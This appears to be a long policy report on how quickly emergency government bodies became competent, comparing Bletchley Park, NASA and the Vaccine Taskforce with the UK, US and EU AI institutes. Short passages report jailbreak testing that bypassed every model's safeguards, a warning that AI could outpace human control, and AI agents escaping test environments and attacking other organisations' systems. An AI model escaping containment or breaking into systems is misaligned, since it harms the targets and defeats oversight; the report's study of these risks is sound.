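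A budget line keeps an organisation running but does not protect its purpose. GDS had plenty of money after 2015, but its influence declined. The White House requested $35 million for the US DOGE Service for the coming year, according to IBTimes UK's *DOGE Initiative Shuts Down After Letting Unqualified Teenagers Rummage Through Private Sensitive* (2026), but the money would pay for a very different team from the one that existed in 2024. 18F was even less secure because it depended on fees and had to keep finding clients to cover its costs.

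**A career path** lets a government keep knowledge that is hard to write down. Alexander and Bonsall could spend their working lives at GCHQ. The US Digital Service, by contrast, normally expected people to leave within four years, and many of the Vaccine Taskforce's experts had jobs to return to. Short postings make it easier to attract experts in an emergency, but the government then has to keep replacing what they know. Gleason wants teams to document their decisions and the reasons for them so that their successors know when to change course. Such records help only if staff have time to make them. The General Services Administration locked 18F's staff out on the night it closed the office, so they could not hand over unfinished work properly.

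## How long each body took to become competent

All six successful bodies gathered a working team within seven months, but the time before anyone could rely on their work varied far more. The table shows months, rounded to the nearest whole number, from the decision to create each body or give it its emergency task. "Weak" marks a milestone based on thin evidence, and "disputed" marks one that sources date or define differently.

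| Body | Counted from | Working team | First usable result | Independent judgement | Full scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | Outbreak of war, 3 September 1939 | Under 1 | 4 to 7 (disputed) | 8 (weak) | 23 to 39 (disputed) |
| OSRD and its predecessor | Roosevelt's approval, 12 June 1940 | 3 | 19 to 21 (weak) | No clear date | 25 to 37 |
| Atomic Energy Commission | Atomic Energy Act, 1 August 1946 | 5 (inherited) | 20 (disputed) | 8 (weak) | No clear date |
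| NASA | Eisenhower's decision, 5 March 1958 | 7 (inherited) | 25 | 37 | 82 to 94 (weak) |
| Government Digital Service | Its creation, March 2011 | 2 | 4 | 37 at the latest (weak) | 45 |
| Vaccine Taskforce | Cabinet Secretary's decision, 25 March 2020 | 2 | 8 | 5 (weak) | 8 |

The US Digital Service is missing because it set performance measures for only one of its goals, which leaves too little to date.

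Sources disagree on when Bletchley reached full scale. Welchman (1986), in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, describes a smoothly running organisation with eight to twelve bombes in August 1941. But two months later he signed the letter asking Churchill for more staff, and Smith counts only six bombes that summer. Output grew quickly, reaching about 39,000 deciphered Enigma messages a month by 1942, according to Copeland in *Enigma*. But the codebreakers could not read the U-boats' four-wheel Enigma until December 1942, so that is a safer date than August 1941.

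The Atomic Energy Commission's figure of 20 months measures the wait for a new weapon design. Its plants were making bomb material from the day it took over. Its early challenge to General Electric relied on part-time advisers. OSRD's date is for microwave radar, and smaller devices may have reached the armed forces sooner. From 2011 the Government Digital Service could refuse spending, but the first firm date for its technical judgement is April 2014, when it began assessing other departments' services. The UK Vaccine Taskforce (2020) dated its own creation to April, and using that date would shorten its times slightly.

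### The same result from different starting dates

Bletchley made its first wartime break into Enigma in mid-January 1940. Codes and Ciphers' *The first breaks into Enigma in Bletchley Park* dates it to 14 January, a few days after Polish and French codebreakers near Paris had succeeded with perforated sheets that Turing brought them in December. Welchman thought Turing delivered the sheets on 17 January and that both teams began breaking messages at once. The disagreement affects which team was first but hardly changes how long Bletchley took.

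The break into Enigma came a little over four months after the outbreak of war and two years after the start of 1938, when Denniston was building his emergency list of academics. The Government Code and Cypher School had been founded 20 years and two months before the break, on 1 November 1919. Welchman says work on the bombe had begun in August 1939, and believes the manufacture of the sheets had too, so counting from September leaves out some of the work.

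The time to competence depends as much on which result is counted as on which start date is used. According to Copeland, Dillwyn Knox, one of the school's veteran codebreakers, broke the Italian navy's simpler Enigma in 1937. If that counts as the first usable result, the school was competent before the war began. But this report counts a break as a result only if someone outside the school relied on it, and the firmest evidence of outside users dates from April 1940. The table therefore gives a range.

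NASA and the Vaccine Taskforce change just as much:

| Result | Starting point | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First wartime Enigma break, January 1940 | School founded, November 1919 | 20 years 2 months |
| | Recruitment list, start of 1938 | 2 years |
| | Outbreak of war, September 1939 | 4 months |
| TIROS 1 weather satellite, April 1960 | NASA's predecessor founded, 1915 | About 45 years |
| | Eisenhower's decision, March 1958 | 2 years 1 month |
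| | NASA opened, October 1958 | 1 year 6 months |
| First Oxford-AstraZeneca dose outside trials, 4 January 2021 | Work on the Oxford method, 2012 | 8 to 9 years |
| | Genetic sequence of the virus released, 10 January 2020 | 12 months |
| | Decision to create the Taskforce, 25 March 2020 | 9 months |

The Oxford case has the best record of earlier preparation. Gilbert (2025), in *Witness Statement of Professor Dame Sarah Gilbert*, explains that she had worked since 2012 on ChAdOx1, a simian virus that cannot reproduce and carries genetic material from the pathogen a vaccine targets. She had already used it against MERS, another coronavirus. Before April 2020, researchers had completed or begun 12 early clinical trials of vaccines made this way, so they knew how to manufacture such a vaccine and what dose to give.

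Gilbert had also planned for an unknown disease. Her bid for money to prepare for one failed, but to write it, she and Oxford's manufacturing staff had to work out how to move faster. They would start each stage before the tests on the previous one had finished. A sterility test, for example, took three weeks. They knew from long experience that a batch would rarely fail it, and a failure would waste materials without causing a delay.

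Her team finished designing the vaccine on 13 January, ten weeks before the decision to create the Taskforce. She learned of the Taskforce from the media on or about 18 April, and the first trial began five days later. By her account, the regulator licensed the vaccine on 30 December, though the government's review gives 2 December, the date of the Pfizer approval. The nine months therefore measure how long the Taskforce needed to help get a vaccine made and delivered, and are almost no guide to how long a government would need to develop one from scratch.

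The middle figures are the most useful for a government planning ahead, because they are closer to the preparation it would have to fund in advance, such as Denniston's two years of lunches and lists or Gilbert's years of small trials. Counting from 1919 includes two decades that the codebreakers spent mostly on other ciphers with little money, and counting from 1915 includes research on aeroplanes in NASA's figure. Counting from the emergency leaves out the preparation.

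### Was buying faster than building?

Across the six bodies, the state of the product when work began seems to matter more than who made it. The Vaccine Taskforce and OSRD both bought from others, but the Taskforce had a usable result in eight months, while OSRD's radar took at least 19 months to reach the armed forces. OSRD could sign contracts within three months, but it was paying for research on devices that did not yet exist. Bletchley and the Government Digital Service did their own work and had results within seven months. NASA combined buying with its own work and took 25 months.

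The Vaccine Taskforce offers a fairer test because it tried buying and building at the same time, with the same leaders and sources of money. The vaccines it bought arrived in December 2020. Its manufacturing investments succeeded where it put equipment into an existing factory or reserved an existing production line. The UK government credits Oxford Biomedica's plant with making the active ingredient for over 76 million doses and Wockhardt's line in Wrexham with filling vials for over 87 million. The three larger projects, in Oxfordshire, Braintree and Darlington, made no vaccine that the country needed in the pandemic. Bad luck in the choice of vaccine partly explains this, but expanding a working facility was clearly quicker than opening a new one.

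Buying could also be slow. COVAX, the international purchasing scheme, sought many of the same vaccines as the Taskforce. It first offered Britain the AstraZeneca vaccine in November 2020, six months after the Taskforce had reached its own outline deal. The Pfizer doses that Britain ordered through COVAX arrived in June 2021, half a year after the Taskforce's first supplies. COVAX had to satisfy many countries and the Taskforce only one, but the comparison does show that having a product to buy was not enough to make a buyer quick.

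Judgement developed on a different timetable from practical results. The Taskforce had it about three months before its first dose, and Clive Dix told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that his team of scientists came together "in a matter of weeks". NASA's engineers showed it a year after their first useful satellite, when they publicly resisted pressure for speed. Unlike the six bodies, the AI Security Institute was founded mainly to judge other people's technology, and it published its first test results thirteen months after receiving its first money.

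### Five explanations and one that is usually left out

People who want to copy these bodies usually credit their speed to an inherited base, money, a narrow goal, a leader with access to the head of government, or the suspension of ordinary rules. Each of these five factors can be present or absent, which makes 32 combinations, and six bodies can cover at most six of them. Most comparisons between whole bodies therefore cannot distinguish between these explanations. It is more informative to compare one body before and after a change, or two teams under the same government.

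Access to the head of government came too late to explain the first results at Bletchley and the Taskforce. The Bletchley codebreakers wrote to Churchill 21 months after their first break. The Taskforce reached its outline deal with AstraZeneca on 17 May 2020, only twelve days after Johnson chose Bingham to lead it, and officials had already been working for weeks. Access probably mattered more for getting started and for growth. Bush had his committee fifteen days after a ten-minute meeting with Roosevelt, and access helped Bletchley grow after October 1941.

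Money and suspended rules do not fully explain how quickly a body became competent. In the spring of 2020 the British government gave money to both the Vaccine Taskforce and the buyers of protective equipment, and suspended rules for both, yet the UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the equipment programme wasted billions. Money and suspended rules may still have been necessary, though small pieces of software did not need much money. The prototype of GOV.UK cost £261,000. The Taskforce was also quick even though it still had to write full business cases. A proper test would need a similar team that bought vaccines under the ordinary spending limits, and there is no known case of one.

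The effect of a narrow goal is hard to isolate at NASA, because the goal of a Moon landing, a much larger budget and Kennedy's personal backing all came in 1961. Los Alamos is clearer evidence, because a deadline for new tests revived it in 1947, before its other problems were solved. But the Synthetic Fuels Corporation also had a precise target and missed it badly.

The remaining possible explanation is the inherited base. All six bodies had one, but this is only weak evidence, since most new government bodies inherit something. The Taskforce's factories are better evidence, because the projects that worked and those that didn't had much the same money, leadership and rules.

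At Bletchley, the method inherited from the Poles lasted about four months. The Polish sheets worked only while German operators enciphered each message's starting position twice, which they stopped doing in May 1940. Hut 6 then exploited two kinds of careless mistake by German operators until the bombes arrived. Welchman argues that the team survived only because he and Travis had started recruiting before the end of 1939, when early success seemed likely but nobody had yet achieved it. He was praising his own decision, but the sequence supports him, since the inherited method produced the first result and new staff kept producing results after it failed.

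The difficulty of the task may explain more than any of these factors, though it gets less attention. Hut 6 and Hut 8 belonged to one organisation, had the same chief and started with the same help from Poland. Hut 6 was reading army and air force messages within five months of the outbreak of war. Hut 8 faced a harder naval system and, according to Welchman, needed captured material that it did not get until March 1941, 18 months into the war. The difference between the two huts, more than a year, is larger than the difference between Bletchley and the Vaccine Taskforce. Because the bodies worked on problems as different as a website and a spacecraft, ranking them by speed tells us little about how well they were organised.

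### What research on other public bodies adds

Studies of ordinary government reorganisations suggest that building a new body from existing ones can be disruptive and expensive. White and Dunleavy's *Making and breaking Whitehall departments* draws on interviews with senior civil servants who had taken part in mergers and demergers of British departments over 30 years. At its launch, LSE reported, the director of the Institute for Government warned that snap decisions can affect a department's performance for up to two years. The Institute's *Creating and dismantling government departments* puts the direct cost of a new department at £15 million or more, plus up to £34 million in lost productivity.

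Civil Service World's *What does a century of MoG changes tell us about Burnham’s approach* breaks the loss down as a productivity fall of roughly 20 per cent among a fifth of the staff, lasting ten months or more. Averaged over the whole department, that is 4 per cent, or about eight working days per person in ten months. The loss would be much harder to bear if the affected fifth were the specialists, like the reactor scientists at the Clinton Laboratories in 1947. These studies also measure the disruption of moving staff who already knew their jobs, which is relevant to NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission but much less to the Vaccine Taskforce.

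A separate body of research looks at "pockets of effectiveness", agencies that work well inside states that mostly don't. Leonard, in *Where Are 'Pockets' of Effective Agencies Likely in Weak Governance States*, treats their existence as well established and lists propositions about where and why they appear. These are propositions to test, so the list doesn't show which are right.

The sociologist Erin McDonnell spent almost two years on fieldwork in Ghana, according to the University of Notre Dame's *On the ground in Ghana*. Her 2017 article compared high-performing organisations there with poor performers in the same state, and added brief historical cases from the United States, China, Kenya and Nigeria, as the Kellogg Institute describes. The comparison partly addresses the selection problem, because the sample includes failures under the same government as the successes.

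McDonnell concludes in *Patchwork Leviathan* that when skilled people and other resources are rare, a state can create an effective organisation by concentrating enough of them in one place, whereas they achieve little if scattered across government. She studied lasting effectiveness in poorer countries rather than speed, and Britain and the United States had far more trained officials. But in a new technical field, a rich state can be just as short of the right people. Denniston had about thirty such people in September 1939, and he put them all in one country house. The Government Digital Service started with a dozen people in one office, but later had eight reviewers covering the spending requests of every department.

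## What the UK AI institute copied

Britain's science department had almost no AI staff to build on, whereas Denniston began the war with a team of codebreakers. In June 2023 the department employed about 1,500 civil servants, and its only researcher in frontier AI, the most advanced models of the day, was Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had paused his doctorate to join that April. Also that April, the government committed £100 million to a new team, the Foundation Model Taskforce. Foundation models are general-purpose AI systems trained on huge amounts of data, such as those behind ChatGPT.

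The new team began with three jobs: researching the safety of AI, finding uses for it in public services, and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities. Its name, remit and place in government then changed several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | The government commits £100 million to the Foundation Model Taskforce |
| June 2023 | Ian Hogarth becomes chair |
| September 2023 | The team becomes the Frontier AI Taskforce |
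| November 2023 | It becomes the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park |
| February 2025 | It becomes the AI Security Institute |
| July 2026 | It moves from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet |

*Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that at the summit the institute took over only the safety research, and the department kept the other two jobs. This gave the institute a narrower task, as the Vaccine Taskforce had after the government set up a separate taskforce for drugs.

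The change of name in 2025 narrowed the institute's task again. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* had listed bias and misinformation among the harms it would study. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the renamed institute would focus on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team that worked with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child abuse. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, said the institute's work would not change, but it had lost bias as a subject.

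### An outside chair with a line to the Prime Minister

Hogarth, like Kate Bingham, was an investor. He had founded the start-up Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and since 2018 he had co-written an annual report on the state of AI. To reduce conflicts of interest, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The UK government gave this as one example of the measures he had accepted, without listing the others.

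The taskforce also copied the Vaccine Taskforce by pairing an outsider, Hogarth, with an experienced official, Ollie Ilott, as director. Ilott had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office and, before that, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth praised his "General Groves" energy, a reference to the officer who directed the Manhattan Project.

Bingham had insisted on reporting directly to Boris Johnson, and Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the Technology Secretary. Sunak moved Ilott out of Downing Street and then made the team permanent within months, which suggests that Hogarth had real access to him.

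The access also continued after Sunak left office. Hogarth was still chair in November 2026, under a third Prime Minister, whereas Bingham served for less than a year. By then the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, and its vice-chair, Jade Leung, had each worked as the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

### Delegated authority

In June 2023 ministers promised that the taskforce would have the "same agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce. In its first progress report that September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) described itself as a start-up that "plays by the same rules as the rest of government". The science department's most senior official was the taskforce's accounting officer, and the Treasury applied its usual controls. The department's normal rules also covered conflicts of interest and the jobs people could take after leaving.

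The Vaccine Taskforce had an accounting officer too, but the Treasury had raised the taskforce's spending limit to £150 million. The AI team's first report mentions no such increase. Of the features ministers said they would copy, the higher spending limit has the least evidence of delivery.

The authority to spend without Treasury approval probably mattered less for the AI team than for vaccines. The team's initial funding was smaller than a single investment that the Vaccine Taskforce could make without that approval. Its main expense was people, so it had more to gain from exemptions to hiring rules, such as the "Class Approvals" it later piloted. In May 2024 Hogarth left readers of his fourth progress report to "speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

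### The advisory board

The taskforce named seven advisers in September 2023:

- Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI
- Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT
- Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Bletchley Park's successor
- Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser
- Alex van Someren, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security
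- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the academy of the medical royal colleges
- Matt Clifford, the vice-chair, an investor who was also helping to organise the summit

The Vaccine Taskforce's first expert board consisted mainly of people who could help it choose and make a vaccine. Hogarth's board instead connected a team of newly arrived researchers to people who knew about secret threats, since three of its seven members came from national security.

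The board moved to the new institute in November 2023. Clifford's later career raised concerns similar to those about the dollar-a-year men. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the UK Parliament published a letter in which the chair of a select committee expressed concern about Clifford's appointment to a global lobbying role.

### Hiring against the AI companies

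Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. He later reported the number of researchers as well:

| Date | Combined experience | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 years | 1 |
| September 2023 | Over 50 years | Not given |
| October 2023 | 150 years | Not given |
| Early 2024 | 168 years | 23 |
| May 2024 | Not given | Over 30 |
| November 2026 | Not given | Over 100 |

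The first rows show very fast growth. Combined years of experience tripled in the seven weeks before the summit, then grew by only 12 per cent between November 2023 and January 2024. But years of experience are a weak measure of capacity. One researcher with 20 years counts as much as four with five years each, although four people can run more tests. A part-time professor may also add as many years as a full-time employee.

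Pay was the main difficulty in recruitment. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, and explained, "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission." Even the later salary ceiling of £145,000 for most staff, though high for the civil service, was far below what AI companies offered.

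The early recruits came mainly from AI companies, academia and non-profits. Leung had led work on governance at OpenAI, and others came from Microsoft and Google DeepMind. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford. Other recruits came from non-profits that study AI risks, such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. Two founders of another non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, joined on secondment, as many of the Vaccine Taskforce's experts had.

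Short appointments had the same drawback here as at the US Digital Service. Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher, was returning to academic work after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social effects of AI, would collaborate in other ways instead of serving as a research director, the role the taskforce had announced for her in October. But the report also announced that Geoffrey Irving would join from Google DeepMind. The previous July, a potential recruit had doubted that the government would ever get "someone like Geoffrey Irving".

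Like OSRD, the team used people it did not employ. It had 11 partner organisations by October 2023 and more than 20 by February 2024. Several partners already knew how to test models for dangerous abilities, so the team did not have to build all of this expertise before starting work.

### Budget and computing

The AI Security Institute says it now receives £66 million a year. The Vaccine Taskforce, which it copied, cost about £91 million to run over roughly three years, so the institute costs more to run each year.

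The UK AI institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth as much as the UK institute, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). In 2026 the British government also announced £500 million for testing frontier AI, defending against cyber-attacks and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* gives no separate figure for the institute.

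Researchers also need computers powerful enough to run and modify large models. In 2023 the institute's researchers first relied on the Prime Minister's data science team, while the department helped launch the Isambard-AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol. The institute had priority access to this and a second machine in Cambridge, part of a £300 million network. By November 2026 it had priority use of a programme worth more than £1.5 billion. It shares these machines with other researchers, so the figure doesn't measure its own resources, but the arrangement gave it computing power it could not have bought from its annual budget.

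### How quickly it became competent

The institute was slower than the Vaccine Taskforce on every measure that has a date. The table counts months from April 2023 for the institute and from 25 March 2020 for the Taskforce.

| Measure | AI institute | Vaccine Taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Working team | 5 | 2 |
| First usable result | 13 | 8 |
| Independent judgement | 13 | 5 (weak) |
| Full scale | No clear date | 8 |

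The comparison is somewhat unfair to the institute. Oxford had already designed its vaccine when the Vaccine Taskforce began, whereas the AI Safety Institute said on its first anniversary that there was "no playbook" for a government body that tested AI. The AI effort also lacked a deadline as urgent as a pandemic, and it had no real team for most of its first five months because Hogarth did not arrive until June.

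The date of the institute's first usable result is also debatable. In November 2023 its researchers demonstrated AI risks to the governments and companies at the summit. By February 2024 they were testing unreleased models but published no results, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone relied on the findings. The clearest early result is Inspect, free software for testing models, which the institute released in May 2024. Within six months other governments and some leading AI companies were using it.

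The institute had tested 16 models by November 2024 and more than 30 by the end of 2025. The number of models tested therefore did not grow as fast as its staff, although newer models can do more and probably take longer to examine. Because AI keeps changing, the institute's task may never have a fixed size by which to judge whether it has reached full scale.

### Evidence of independent judgement

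For its first two years, the AI Security Institute shared most of its results only with governments and AI companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, was the first broad public summary of those results. According to the report, models completed under 9 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025.

The institute's specialists also looked for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is good evidence of independent judgement, because the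 institute's own staff could measure the companies' progress and show where the companies' protections failed.

The institute's evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 had a more immediate effect. The institute found further improvement on cyber puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. It stressed that the model had received explicit instructions and access under controlled conditions. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the findings alarmed people outside the technology industry and that ministers wrote to businesses that week, urging their boards to treat cybersecurity as a priority. This is stronger evidence that ministers valued the institute's work than that the institute could prove a company wrong.

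On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors wrote to warn the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about AI companies' growing use of AI to develop their next models (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed, though they remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

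The argument, which Inc. Russia (2026) summarises, has four steps:

1. AI systems already do a growing share of AI research. In August 2026 Anthropic's models did most of the work on 26 per cent of its research tasks, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 per cent in February.
2. If this continues, AI systems might design better ones with little human help, and those might design better ones again.
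3. Even partial automation is risky. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and a missed error could affect later models.
4. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, so governments may learn what these models can do only after a long delay.

The directors acknowledged that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, and that AI systems still struggle to interpret ambiguous results. They drew on three years of the institute's research, but many of the figures for the first step were the companies' internal estimates. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of independent judgement than the jailbreak tests, in which the institute produced its own data.

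The letter is strong evidence of access. Burnham quoted it to a parliamentary committee the day after it was dated and made AI safety the main aim of Britain's G20 presidency. But he had also asked the institute to publish it, so this does not show that the institute could publish a warning that a Prime Minister wanted to keep quiet.

### What critics said

When the institute opened, critics argued that it might slow innovation or duplicate companies' own work, according to Eastern Eye. Michelle Donelan, then Technology Secretary, had an answer to the charge of duplication. She told a parliamentary committee that companies' safety research had no common standard, and that only governments could run tests requiring very sensitive national security knowledge (Donelan 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). The later findings support her. A company that tests its own model has an interest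 in the result and cannot easily compare its safeguards with its rivals'.

Because the early results were secret, outsiders found it hard to assess the institute's work. The institute replied that results often contained sensitive material, and that it never certified a model as safe. Sensitivity is a good reason to withhold details of a possible weapon, but a weaker reason to wait two years before publishing general trends.

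By 2026 critics worried more about whether the institute could keep its access to models, which depends on the companies' goodwill. In September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. According to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, the week before. The spokesperson did not say in that reply whether Anthropic had withheld the model.

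Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, call the institute highly effective. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before models were released and with attracting technical talent despite lower pay. They worry that the way it works relies on early access. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, went further in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, suggesting that transparency be a condition for AI companies that want to operate in Britain.

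### Two more taskforces in 2026

In July 2026 Burnham created the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce to spread the use of AI through public services and the economy. Sir Patrick Vallance, now Lord Vallance, chairs it, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, leads it. The government said the Vaccine Taskforce had shown that such a unit could "drive extraordinary outcomes", according to Tech.eu.

Some news reports say that Vallance ran the Vaccine Taskforce. The government's official review credits him with scientific leadership, but Bingham was the chair.

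The new taskforce's job is also less like Bingham's than the comparison suggests. She needed a handful of contracts with companies that wanted to sell, whereas bringing AI into public services means changing how departments work, which is closer to what the Government Digital Service attempted. That team relied on its power to block departments' spending. The government gave few details of the AI Taskforce's remit, so it was unclear at the launch whether the taskforce would have a similar power. Finding public uses for AI had been one of the Foundation Model Taskforce's original jobs in 2023, before the department took that job back.

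The armed forces received more of the freedom that ministers had promised Hogarth. In June 2026 Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, launched the Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, which reports directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces. The taskforce is meant to start with a few urgent problems, such as processing intelligence quickly enough to help commanders and using AI in military planning. An advisory group of technical and ethical experts was to follow.

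The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* promises the military unit "exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls", but does not specify which controls or set a spending limit. The Vaccine Taskforce had exact spending limits, which made it easier to scrutinise. Like the Vaccine Taskforce, the military unit has direct access to top leadership and combines officials with outside experts, although the announcement does not mention the earlier taskforce.

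## What AI institutes lacked

In late 2026, despite its staff and its access to the Prime Minister, the UK institute could test a company's model only if the company agreed. The US institute has a similar job but much less money and less support from its government. The European AI Office, part of the European Union's executive, the European Commission, has legal powers over AI companies that neither national institute has.

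The table compares the American and European bodies with the earlier ones.

| Feature | Earlier bodies | US institute | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product to deliver | Decrypts, radar sets, spacecraft, websites, vaccines | Test results, which it stopped publishing in June 2026 | Enforcement of a law |
| Purchasing power | Large at OSRD, NASA and the Vaccine Taskforce | $10 million a year | Not a buyer, but can fine companies |
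| Legal authority | Strongest at the Atomic Energy Commission | None over companies | Can demand documents, test models and restrict their sale |
| Inherited base | Staff, laboratories or methods in almost every case | Its parent agency's experience of measurement | The Commission's experience of enforcing technology law |
| Access to the thing studied | Intercepted it, owned it or bought it | Voluntary agreements | A legal right since August 2026 |
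| An agreed emergency | War, Sputnik or a pandemic, though not for the Government Digital Service | Officials disagreed | Treats incidents as possible breaches of the law |

A public body that supplies a product has users who would miss the body if it closed. Hospitals were waiting for the Vaccine Taskforce's doses, but an AI institute mainly produces findings, which a company or minister can ignore. Its successes are also hard to see, because a fault that a company fixes before release does no harm.

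Purchasing power gives a government body something to bargain with. The Vaccine Taskforce could pay a company early or help it run a trial, and OSRD could let a contract expire and give the work to another laboratory. An AI institute can offer a company little except useful test results, so it has no obvious response if the company withholds a model from testing.

When officials agree that there is an emergency, they relax their own rules and stop arguing about who is in charge. American officials never reached such an agreement in 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wanted security to count for more in testing. David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

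### The American institute

The US government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement. In 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a name that includes President Trump's preferred term for AI.

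The US institute was renamed CAISI, but its funding stayed the same. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that it received $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two years. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the figure at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The article adds that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

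Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told Congress in July that the experts the institute needs could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted to recruit them for "tours of duty", which would make hiring easier but carry the same risk of losing knowledge as the US Digital Service's short appointments. Representative Jay Obernolte thought the institute would eventually need about $100 million a year, but his bill to establish it in law would provide only $20 million. A House committee advanced the bill in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

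The institute relies on voluntary agreements with the companies. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the testing works:

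1. A company gives the institute a model, often before release.
2. The company frequently reduces or removes the model's safeguards, so that testers can measure what it is able to do and not just what it refuses to do.
3. Specialists from other agencies may join the tests, some of which can take place in classified settings.
4. The institute shares what it finds, and the company decides whether to change the model.

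By then the institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. How much they found is less clear. According to Transformer, the safety documents that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute discovered and none that the American one did. This is only weak evidence that the American tests were less thorough, because companies choose what to include in these documents and classified findings would not appear.

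The institute's standing within the government fell during 2026. In April the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. In May the Commerce Department took the details of the new testing agreements off its website, and in June officials told the institute to stop publishing its assessments. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

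The institute also had little influence on the biggest decision about a model that year. It tested Anthropic's Mythos days before the government restricted exports of the model, but Transformer describes the decision as the result of a contest among the President's advisers in which those tests seem to have had little effect. In a June executive order, the President then asked security agencies to build a separate, classified process for testing models' cyber abilities.

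In October the White House planned to move three of the institute's senior officials into its own offices, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* in November, staff were informally reporting there and the institute still had no permanent head. Some hoped the move would bring it more money and prominence, while critics feared the White House might alter or suppress the institute's findings.

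Direct access to the head of government helped Vannevar Bush and Kate Bingham get decisions and money. It is riskier for a body that may have to report that a favoured company's model is unsafe. The order to stop publishing makes the critics' concern reasonable, though there is no public evidence that anyone has changed a result.

### The European AI Office

The European Union's AI Act gave the AI Office enforcement powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan 2026), the Commission can now evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases.

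The office first used these powers within a month, to request information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The office asked leading developers about security, outside testing and post-release monitoring of their models. Separately, it sent requests to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

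During the summer, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' computers. On 6 November the office asked the two companies how many such incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe.

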